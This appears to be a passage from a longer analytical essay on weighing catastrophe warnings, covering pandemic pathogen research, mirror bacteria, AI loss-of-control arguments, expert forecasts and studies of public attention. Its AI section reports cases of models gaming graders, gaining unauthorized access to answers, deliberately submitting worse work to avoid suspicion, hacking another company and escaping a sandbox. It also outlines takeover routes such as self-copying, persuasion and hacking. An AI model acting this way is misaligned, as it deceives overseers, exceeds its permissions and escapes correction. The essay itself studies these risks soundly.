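The ferret experiments did not create the feared pandemic virus. None of the ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air died, and ferrets are an imperfect guide to people. The experiments showed that the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, but not whether it would keep its other dangerous traits.

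Experts also disagreed about whether the work made people safer. Supporters thought it would help them recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses, while critics feared an accident or misuse. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out details, then supported publication of revised papers in 2012. Hansson's test of alternative effects is hard to apply here because both the harm and the benefit had a credible mechanism.

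In a 2018 paper, Canadian researchers described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people. But smallpox virus officially survives in only two laboratories, and the paper strengthened the case that smallpox could return even if those samples were destroyed. Advisers to the World Health Organization had already concluded this in 2015, so for them the paper confirmed a prediction. An experienced team did the work, so it is weak evidence of what a beginner could achieve.

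### From separate parts to a probability

Millett and Snyder-Beattie try to estimate the risk of extinction in several ways. One starts with Gryphon Scientific's figures for laboratory accidents. They double these to include deliberate misuse, multiply by four to include research in other countries, and then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe. With the higher accident figure, the annual risk is:

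0.001 × 2 × 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0000008

That is 8 in 10 million. They admit that the 1 in 10,000 is "somewhat arbitrary", although the answer depends on it completely.

Another method extrapolates from past terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, in which an attack with ten times as many victims was about a third as likely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend this pattern to attacks that kill more than five billion people and assume that a tenth of those would lead to extinction. But the worst attacks in the record had thousands of casualties, and the pattern may not hold about a million times beyond the data.

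The table converts these estimates to annual risks, along with Ord's figure of 1 in 30 by 2100 for engineered pandemics.

| Basis of the estimate | Approximate annual risk |
|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference (2% by 2100) | 1 in 4,600 |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Pattern of past terrorist attacks | 1 in 700,000 |
| Pattern of past wars | 1 in 2 million |
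| Ord's judgement (1 in 30 by 2100) | 1 in 2,400 |

The highest figure is about 26,000 times the lowest. The two highest are judgements, and the others include guesses about the most important steps. Even so, the lowest would mean about 130 expected deaths a year among people now alive, slightly more than what Kent considered unacceptable for a collider. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that some spending on prevention is worthwhile even on their lowest estimates, mainly because they also count future generations.

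Thorstad thinks Ord's 1 in 30 estimate needs much better support. He points out that the American report on this research, which runs to about a thousand pages, models at most 80 million deaths and never mentions extinction. He also accuses Ord of describing the size of the Soviet weapons programme while leaving out its failures. Ord, Millett and Snyder-Beattie all say that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity, but Thorstad says the research on the group shows this is false.

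These objections show that the number is poorly supported, but not that the hazard is fictional. The number is hundreds of times higher than the estimates based on past attacks and accidents, and Ord offers little support for it beyond the expectation that biotechnology will become more powerful and more widely available. Thorstad is less convincing when he calls the claim extraordinary, because no large body of evidence contradicts the idea that people could one day engineer such a pathogen. As another reader replied, evidence about amateur biology in 2023 can't show what amateurs will be able to do in 2085.

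### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components, with minor exceptions. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, June 2026) introduces the idea by comparing it to the mirror universes of science fiction.

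Nobody has made a mirror organism, and in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues thought it would take at least another decade. The 38 scientists nevertheless concluded that nobody should create one. Most had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major risk, and some had hoped to build them.

Immune systems detect invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, much as a right-handed glove fits only a right hand. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being broken into the pieces that immune cells examine, and they do not reliably cause the body to make antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually kills them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria entering the same way would survive and multiply.

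Mirror bacteria would be safe from the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and probably from many of the microbes that eat bacteria. They could find some food outside a laboratory, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. If they spread like an invasive species, they might infect many kinds of animals and plants. Doctors could treat some patients with mirror antibiotics, but it would be impossible to treat entire forests and oceans.

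Scientists have observed how mirror proteins behave and that ordinary bacteria can enter the body, but not how an immune system would respond to a whole mirror bacterium or how such a bacterium would fare in soil. Adamala and colleagues reflect this in their wording, saying that mirror bacteria would "likely" evade many immune defences, but only that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

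The scientists describe a mechanism and have evidence for several parts of it, so the second phrase is more than a mere possibility argument, though it sounds like one. The argument also passes Hansson's test of alternative effects. Mirror molecules may make useful medicines, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria, so nobody has described a benefit of the bacteria comparable to the harm. The case also has Hansson's marks of a serious warning, because the organism would be new, could spread without limit and would disturb complex ecosystems.

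The steps of the mechanism are not independent, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were. Reversed handedness would protect the bacteria from immune systems, viruses and predators, so someone who accepts one of these effects has reason to find the others more likely. But it would also make much of the world's food useless to them. The risk depends on whether the protection outweighs the loss of food, and nobody has measured that.

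### Objections to the warning

The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a September 2025 workshop where participants disagreed about how the immune system would respond to mirror organisms. One said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism. Some proposed testing mirror molecules in animals or lab-grown tissue. Such tests could reduce the uncertainty without creating a mirror organism.

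The absence of mirror bacteria in nature is little evidence that they would fail if someone made them. Evolution works in small steps and couldn't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once, so mirror bacteria may never have arisen.

The history of genetic engineering is a better objection. In the 1970s scientists paused some experiments because they feared that altered bacteria would escape and cause disease. They later resumed the work under safety rules, and decades of it have produced no such epidemic. This record is a good reason to distrust a general fear of engineered bacteria, but it is less reassuring about mirror bacteria, because the earlier organisms were built from molecules of ordinary handedness and remained exposed to immune systems, viruses and predators.

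The workshop was not wholly independent of the people who wrote the original warning, because 11 of them make up the advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked for the workshop. The National Academies nevertheless published the participants' doubts. Scientists who argue against a project they once hoped to complete are also giving something up, which makes their warning more credible than if they were promoting their own work.

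### The response so far

Scientists and governments took up the warning about mirror bacteria quickly, considering that the bacteria don't exist. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders not to create them. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the people who issued the warning do not believe that anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

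In July 2026, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) went further and advised the American government to begin work on legislation and treaties, because these take a long time. It treated countermeasures only as a limited backup. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection could give some warning of an escape, but it would not restore an ecosystem that mirror bacteria had already invaded.

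Adamala and colleagues want to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and to stop anyone from producing certain essential parts, such as a complete mirror genome. But they recommend no new limits on using mirror molecules in medicine and want most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue. Some workshop participants wanted clearer stopping points between permitted and prohibited work, and one thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk.

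### Where the four views give opposite advice

Asking for precedent works best for natural pandemics, where people can count past cases and compare death tolls. It also works well for laboratory escapes if people combine the record of accidents with what they know about how diseases spread. For engineered organisms, the lack of past victims may reflect how new the technology is, so it becomes more useful to ask how such an organism could cause a catastrophe.

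For deliberate attacks, the fourth view adds the history of the prediction, which the mechanism leaves out. For decades, people have predicted easy biological weapons with each new technology, while weapons programmes kept struggling with practical skills. That is a reason to test what attackers can do before assuming the worst, but not to stop screening DNA orders in the meantime.

People who require a precedent and people who accept a well-supported mechanism disagree most about engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria. A strict requirement for precedent would allow scientists to build mirror bacteria until one had done harm. People who accept the mechanism as sufficient would try to prevent their creation, and their case is stronger because an escape might be irreversible.

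The size of a possible disaster isn't enough to decide which research to stop, because a ban that blocks more useful research needs a more probable disaster to justify it. Someone who considered only the size of the disaster might support banning all synthetic-cell research, but the evidence about mirror bacteria supports banning only work towards creating them.

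## Where AI catastrophe passes and fails the tests

People who predict that AI will escape human control and ruin the world are making four claims. They expect that AI systems will become far more capable than people, that some of these systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend, that such systems will have the means to cause irreversible harm worldwide, and that people will fail to stop them. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Some of the evidence comes from past events and some from experiments, while the rest is conjecture about systems that nobody has built.

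The four claims describe only one route to disaster. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish it from accidents and misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. The terrorist would supply the harmful aim, so proving that machines will never develop aims of their own would not rule out that danger.

People also mean different things by "losing control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a definition from Bengio and colleagues, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Humanity might recover in the first case, and even in the second, people might live on in a world they no longer ran. Extinction is the most extreme outcome, so claims about it need the most evidence.

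### Systems far more capable than people

Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025. They concluded that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working on their own. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

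These results soon went out of date. By late 2026 the strongest agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

It is still conjecture that AI will keep improving until it outperforms people at almost everything. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow before 2030 for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

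In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider several reasons to expect AI progress to halt. Intelligence may be a collection of separate abilities rather than a single quantity, developers may run out of human data to train on, and today's designs may never learn to plan. They answer that a lack of data or the wrong design may hold AI back for decades, but probably not for the few thousand years their argument covers. That long period makes their claim easier to defend, but less useful to a government deciding what to do this year.

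They also argue that a catastrophe may not require superintelligence. If millions of AIs with roughly human abilities ran much of the economy and many weapons systems, a conflict between them and people could still be disastrous.

Some sceptics accept the claim about capabilities. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismisses predictions of extinction by 2030 but says that superintelligent machines will presumably exist eventually.

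### Aims that nobody intended

Swoboda and colleagues explain the usual argument with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat. Developers may likewise give a system a goal that differs from what they want. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off and it has plenty of resources, so systems with very different goals might all resist correction.

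*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested a related possibility on OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI trained o3 partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that instead. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

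To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other's, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which they had to choose between finishing the task and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

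A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The researchers used preferences about coding style to check whether the later version was just more responsive to documents of any kind. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader when the documents set the grader's preferences against someone else's, but its behaviour changed comparatively little when they set two other authorities against each other.

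Neither version had received safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how OpenAI's released o3 would behave. Højmark and colleagues suspect that safety training may not remove the problem, because a model that pursues high scores could learn which answers the safety graders reward. The worry is reasonable, but they did not test it. Seeking a high score is also very different from seeking to take over the world, although they suggest that an extreme version of such a model might try to seize control of the grading.

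Even so, this part of the prediction now meets Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis, because it would have counted against the prediction if the two copies had behaved alike.

Models have also misbehaved when nobody was trying to make them. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

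A more public case followed in July 2026, when a system trained to look for security flaws escaped human control and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Some people called it a "warning shot". ABC News compared the event to science fiction, and the fear of losing control of machines does appear in earlier fiction. The computing pioneer Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* when he wrote about it.

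In *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, Kervin (2026) describes the July incident less dramatically. The models were trying to cheat on a benchmark (a standard test of ability), and nobody had told them not to hack anyone.

This makes the incident sound less like a rebellion, but it fits the story of Midas fairly well. The models pursued a high score by a method nobody wanted, and a rule against that method would have helped only if someone had thought of it in advance. The incident doesn't show that an AI would hold on to a harmful aim for months while people tried to correct it, and that remains conjecture.

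### The means to do irreversible harm

AI already helps people do some kinds of harm, though none of this harm has been both worldwide and irreversible. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners later found no clear benefit from AI.

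In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American research institute RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Its researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one involving nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, biological pathogens or geoengineering. It could not show that any of the three would certainly lead to extinction, but it could not rule it out either. A disaster that killed 99.99% of the people now alive would still leave about 800,000. To cause extinction, an AI would need to aim at it, control important physical systems, keep itself running without human help, and deceive or persuade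 people long enough to avoid being stopped.

Marcus thinks the prediction is weakest in explaining how machines would kill every last human. Someone would still have to explain this even if the machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over, and nobody could unplug them. Marcus has never seen anyone do so with any sophistication, and says that people who predict extinction seem to know nothing about how wars work. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing.

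RAND's study gives Marcus some support, because its researchers looked for a conclusive route to extinction and didn't find one. But after examining each route, they still wouldn't call any of them impossible, so the study is a poor basis for dismissing extinction as fantasy.

Yudkowsky answers this kind of objection with an analogy to chess. An amateur playing the best chess program can't say which moves will beat him, but he can be sure he will lose, so we can sometimes predict a result without knowing the method. However, we know the program can force a win because we have watched programs beat amateurs many times, and we have no similar record of anything exterminating a technological species. Physical limits, such as the time it takes to build a factory, might prevent an extermination however clever the attacker is.

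Marcus's objection also applies mainly to extinction. A machine wouldn't have to find every survivor to cause a global catastrophe, or to leave humanity permanently without control of its future. Nuclear weapons could already cause a global catastrophe, and the critics Blake Richards and colleagues point out that a flawed and fairly stupid AI could set off a disaster if someone connected it to those weapons.

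### Whether people would see it coming

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that people would have plenty of warning before a superintelligent AI could destroy them. They say one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment. AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and buildings. It could survive without people only if machines did all the mining, shipping, manufacturing and repair, and each major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

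They also think a superintelligent AI would want to keep people alive while it needed them, as people need plants for oxygen. This isn't very comforting, since we have cleared forests despite needing plants. But their point about physical dependence is strong, and Bareis and colleagues found that most academic papers on the subject ignore it.

Richards and colleagues' other warning signs include governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction and a large expansion of the buildings and power supplies that AI uses. Because people would see these signs, the researchers believe the danger does not yet need to be a global priority. They do not say extinction is impossible, and they support some research into it.

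Swoboda and colleagues divide these opportunities into those that come before a superintelligence exists and those that come after. They have little hope for the later ones. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and break into military networks. It could also copy itself to many places, or embed itself so deeply in the power grid that switching it off would cause chaos.

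That reply relies heavily on defining superintelligence as something that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Such a system would probably be very persuasive and good at hacking, but we can't infer from the definition how quickly it could obtain robots or power stations. So Richards and colleagues may still be right that physical dependence would slow it down.

Swoboda and colleagues are more convincing about the period before superintelligence. To stop in time, people would have to recognize they were about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it. Researchers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do. In 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to pause for six months, and no leading laboratory did.

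Testing may not give reliable warning either. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

Some of the warning signs have since appeared. Developers have announced plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. Richards and colleagues pointed out that people control this expansion, but so far they have mostly approved it. But the economy is nowhere near fully automated, and no government is known to have given an AI the power to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep that power.

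An AI hacking a company on its own was not on the list. It happened while people were still doing the mining and building the power stations, so other serious incidents may also come earlier than Richards and colleagues expected.

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and would turn off the computers. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a small-scale case in which an agent reached the internet from a sandbox, a closed environment that OpenAI was using for training. OpenAI did stop the agent, as Schmidt would have expected, but two and a half hours is a long time if a system can copy itself elsewhere.

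Other critics argue that every AI disaster would require some human failing, such as carelessness or greed, so we should work on those failings and forget about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if we count every bad decision behind a disaster as a human failing, the claim is true of all technology and we learn very little from it. We would have to study the disasters to find out which failings matter most.

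### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues turn the argument round and ask how humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles could keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or people could ban the research. If powerful systems did appear, their goals might lead them to leave us alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Any one of these would be enough, just as a single correct objection would be enough in Hanania's calculation. If each has an even chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is:

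0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06

To bring the risk below 1 in 1,000, each would need about an 82% chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out a significant risk without being unreasonably confident.

An 82% chance of success for each of the four protections seems less reasonable when applied to particular cases. It would mean, for example, an 82% chance that scientific obstacles hold AI back for thousands of years. Someone who puts that chance at only 10% would need about 90% for each of the other three protections to reach the same overall risk. The same pressures could also defeat several protections together, since companies racing each other are likely to resist a ban and to hurry their safety work.

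The weak point in this calculation is the word "powerful", which Cappelen and colleagues use for systems capable of threatening human survival. Marcus could accept that AI will become much cleverer than people and still doubt that it will ever be powerful in this sense. The first probability in their method should therefore reflect that doubt as well as how fast AI is improving.

### Alice, Bob and the moving Moon

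In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether researchers could settle the question with a mathematical model before anyone builds a dangerous machine. They illustrate the difficulty with an example in which Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob agrees that it is pointing straight at the Moon, but says the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. Alice and Bob decide to use a model to find out who is right.

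If Alice and Bob choose a model in which the Moon stands still, the rocket will hit it every time, and they will learn nothing about Bob's objection. The real Moon travels about 265,000 kilometres during a three-day flight, or 76 times its own diameter. A model with a moving Moon would be better, but still inadequate if it left out the Moon's size. They can ignore many details, as long as they keep the ones Bob's argument depends on.

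Kovarik and colleagues apply this to the hypothesis that a machine pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The argument is that we can't specify our values perfectly, that a machine with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to take the world apart for resources, and that humans need the world intact. Restrictions wouldn't help against a powerful enough machine. If we told a robot to stay inside a chalk circle, it could rub out the chalk or build another robot to act outside the circle.

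A model that could test this argument would need several features:

- Harm can't be a simple label. A machine that chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" avoids the problem of specifying what people value.
- The machine must be able to take apart almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The machine must have some way around restrictions, such as copying itself or manipulating people.

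Experts must also be able to solve the model, which means finding a strategy for the machine and proving that it is close to the best. They can do this for simple games, but those lack most of the features on the list, and nobody can solve the real world, which has them all. Each feature seems to make a model harder to solve, so there may be no solvable model that has them all. Experiments might not help either, because they could require building the powerful AI that people fear. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

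People could use this argument to support either caution or scepticism. A worried reader may say the lack of a proof shouldn't reassure anyone, and a sceptic may say nobody should regulate on the basis of something science can't detect.

By itself, the argument supports neither conclusion. If no solvable model could reveal the danger, researchers will fail to find one that does, whether or not the danger exists. That failure therefore has a Bayes factor of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. The argument does weaken any confident claim based on a simple model, whether the model's AI turns out harmless or destroys everything.

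It also allows more scientific study than the word "invisible" suggests. Kovarik and colleagues note that researchers may be able to study parts of the problem separately, and the o3 experiment is an example. Their hypothesis also assumes a machine with unlimited ability to pursue its goal, which may never exist. Even proving the hypothesis wouldn't show how capable a real system would have to be to become dangerous.

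### What experts and forecasters have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 people estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. About half were experts, and the rest were forecasters with excellent records. In 2023 a group that included researchers from AI Impacts, an organization that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI, and published their estimates in 2024.

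| Who answered | Question | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% |
| Skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% |
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey | Will AI cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power? | 5% |
| Worried participants in the 22-person study | Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 20% |
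| Sceptical participants in the 22-person study | Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 0.12% |

The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. The skilled forecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a good reason to treat their 2022 views on AI progress as outdated. It doesn't show that their estimates of extinction were too low, since they could have misjudged AI's progress in mathematics and still be right about the risk of extinction.

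In the 2023 survey, the researchers also asked a separate group of respondents how likely it was that people would fail to control AI and that this would cause extinction or a similar loss of power. The median answer was 10%, twice what the first group gave for such a disaster from AI by any route. This is the conjunction fallacy again, as with the forecasters in Istanbul.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AI with general human-level abilities. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone could agree with both statements, because a risk can deserve attention even if today's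 methods will not produce it.

In a September 2026 post that Marcus quotes, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic personally put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Swoboda and colleagues note that prominent experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would call all these numbers guesses. Even the sceptics' median of 0.12% is far too high for Price to call tiny. At that probability, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is about ten million.

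### Where the experts part ways

Field found that experts tended to fall into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of the debate. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all try to survive and gather resources.

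The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. One way to test them would be to teach the arguments to a randomly chosen half of a group of researchers, then ask the whole group to estimate the risk.

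The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* looks for the source of the dispute in what people say. It uses AI models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these arguments and had no reservations about 196. The paper then pairs optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and identifies the points on which each pair conflicts.

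About 40% of the basic disagreements concerned what causes what, 26% forecasts, 11% values, and only 19% present facts. Yet facts made up 39% of what the speakers said to support their conclusions.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and a few talkative guests can appear in many of the pairs. The statistical analysis accounts for this repetition, but it cannot correct for the host's choice of guests.

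Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about the risk from AI. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can fix problems as they arise, and thinks that good AI systems will protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster. Researchers can collect evidence about how gradually AI improves, but it is much harder to test whether people could recover from a failure that has never happened.

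The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's study spent weeks discussing such differences, and neither side changed its views much. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was an independent evaluator finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected that learning whether this happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

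## How the judgement changes public and policy attention

Missed warnings and false alarms both do harm. Critics of AI warnings often complain about the harm from false alarms, and researchers have tested part of that complaint.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price criticized complained that talk of an AI doomsday draws attention away from the harm AI does today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

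Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the prose similar across topics. The researchers then asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the average effect of reading about extinction.

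| What participants rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant after correction) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 (not significant after correction) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline after correction) | +0.11 (not significant) |

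The headlines made people take extinction more seriously without making them consistently less worried about present harms, which they still thought much more likely.

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The three experiments tested 69 hypotheses, and if none had been true, three or four would still have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. The third experiment didn't reproduce the fall. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible.

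Hoes is unlikely to have tilted the result in favour of people who warn about extinction. She called their concern "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, as quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

The experiments can't settle the whole complaint, because newspaper space is more limited than people's ability to worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites other researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

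Some critics add that warnings of extinction attract investment, and that the resulting hype distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. They accept that technology executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from these harms, but executives can do that whether or not anyone mentions extinction.

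### What fiction does to people's opinions

Few experiments have tested whether fiction changes how people judge real risks. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe one on the website Good Authority. It concerned autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners against these weapons call them "killer robots", and the campaigners' opponents say the name exploits fears that people got from films.

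Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Calling them "killer robots" didn't increase opposition. Asking about science-fiction films before asking about the weapons, rather than after, made no significant difference overall. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if the film questions came first. But their viewing habits weren't randomly assigned, so something else about them may explain their opposition.

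Carpenter says the name seems to affect how the media cover the campaign, even though it doesn't change what the public thinks of the weapons.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 815 Americans and also found that wording mattered little. Four groups read neutral articles about chatbot technology or recommendation systems, some of which described the systems in human terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while another referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made no substantial difference to what readers believed about AI. A fifth group of 97 people changed their views substantially after reading published articles that warned of catastrophe.

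People therefore seem to respond more to a warning's content than to whether its language resembles science fiction. But Hou and colleagues measured opinions right after one reading, and repeated exposure might have a different effect.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The fiction didn't reduce their trust in politics, although many people had assumed it would.

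In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest and asked them to imagine good and bad futures with AI. For the bad ones, about a third just named a film such as *The Matrix* and expected the interviewer to understand. They didn't usually treat the films as forecasts, though they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. Most of the students struggled to describe a good future in any detail. Interviews can't show whether films made the bad futures easier to describe, but these suggest that someone can mention *The Terminator* without expecting it to happen.

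Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaigning organizations, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize people for long. In their view, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Their evidence suggests that messages about jobs and mental health raise more concern.

A more personal story might help with the last problem. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which Americans spent about six minutes working with an AI to write a story about themselves. In the story, cuts to research training grants had left them waiting 14 months to see a specialist. The paper concludes that such stories make distant policy risks feel closer. But a delayed appointment is much easier to imagine than human extinction, so the method may not work as well for catastrophes.

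None of these experiments tests how people respond when critics call a warning science fiction. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same warning and evidence, telling only one group that critics call the warning science fiction, and comparing how much each group would spend on precautions.

### *WarGames* and computer security

On 4 June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting four days later, while some of the legislators present tried not to smile. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months of studies and meetings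 followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

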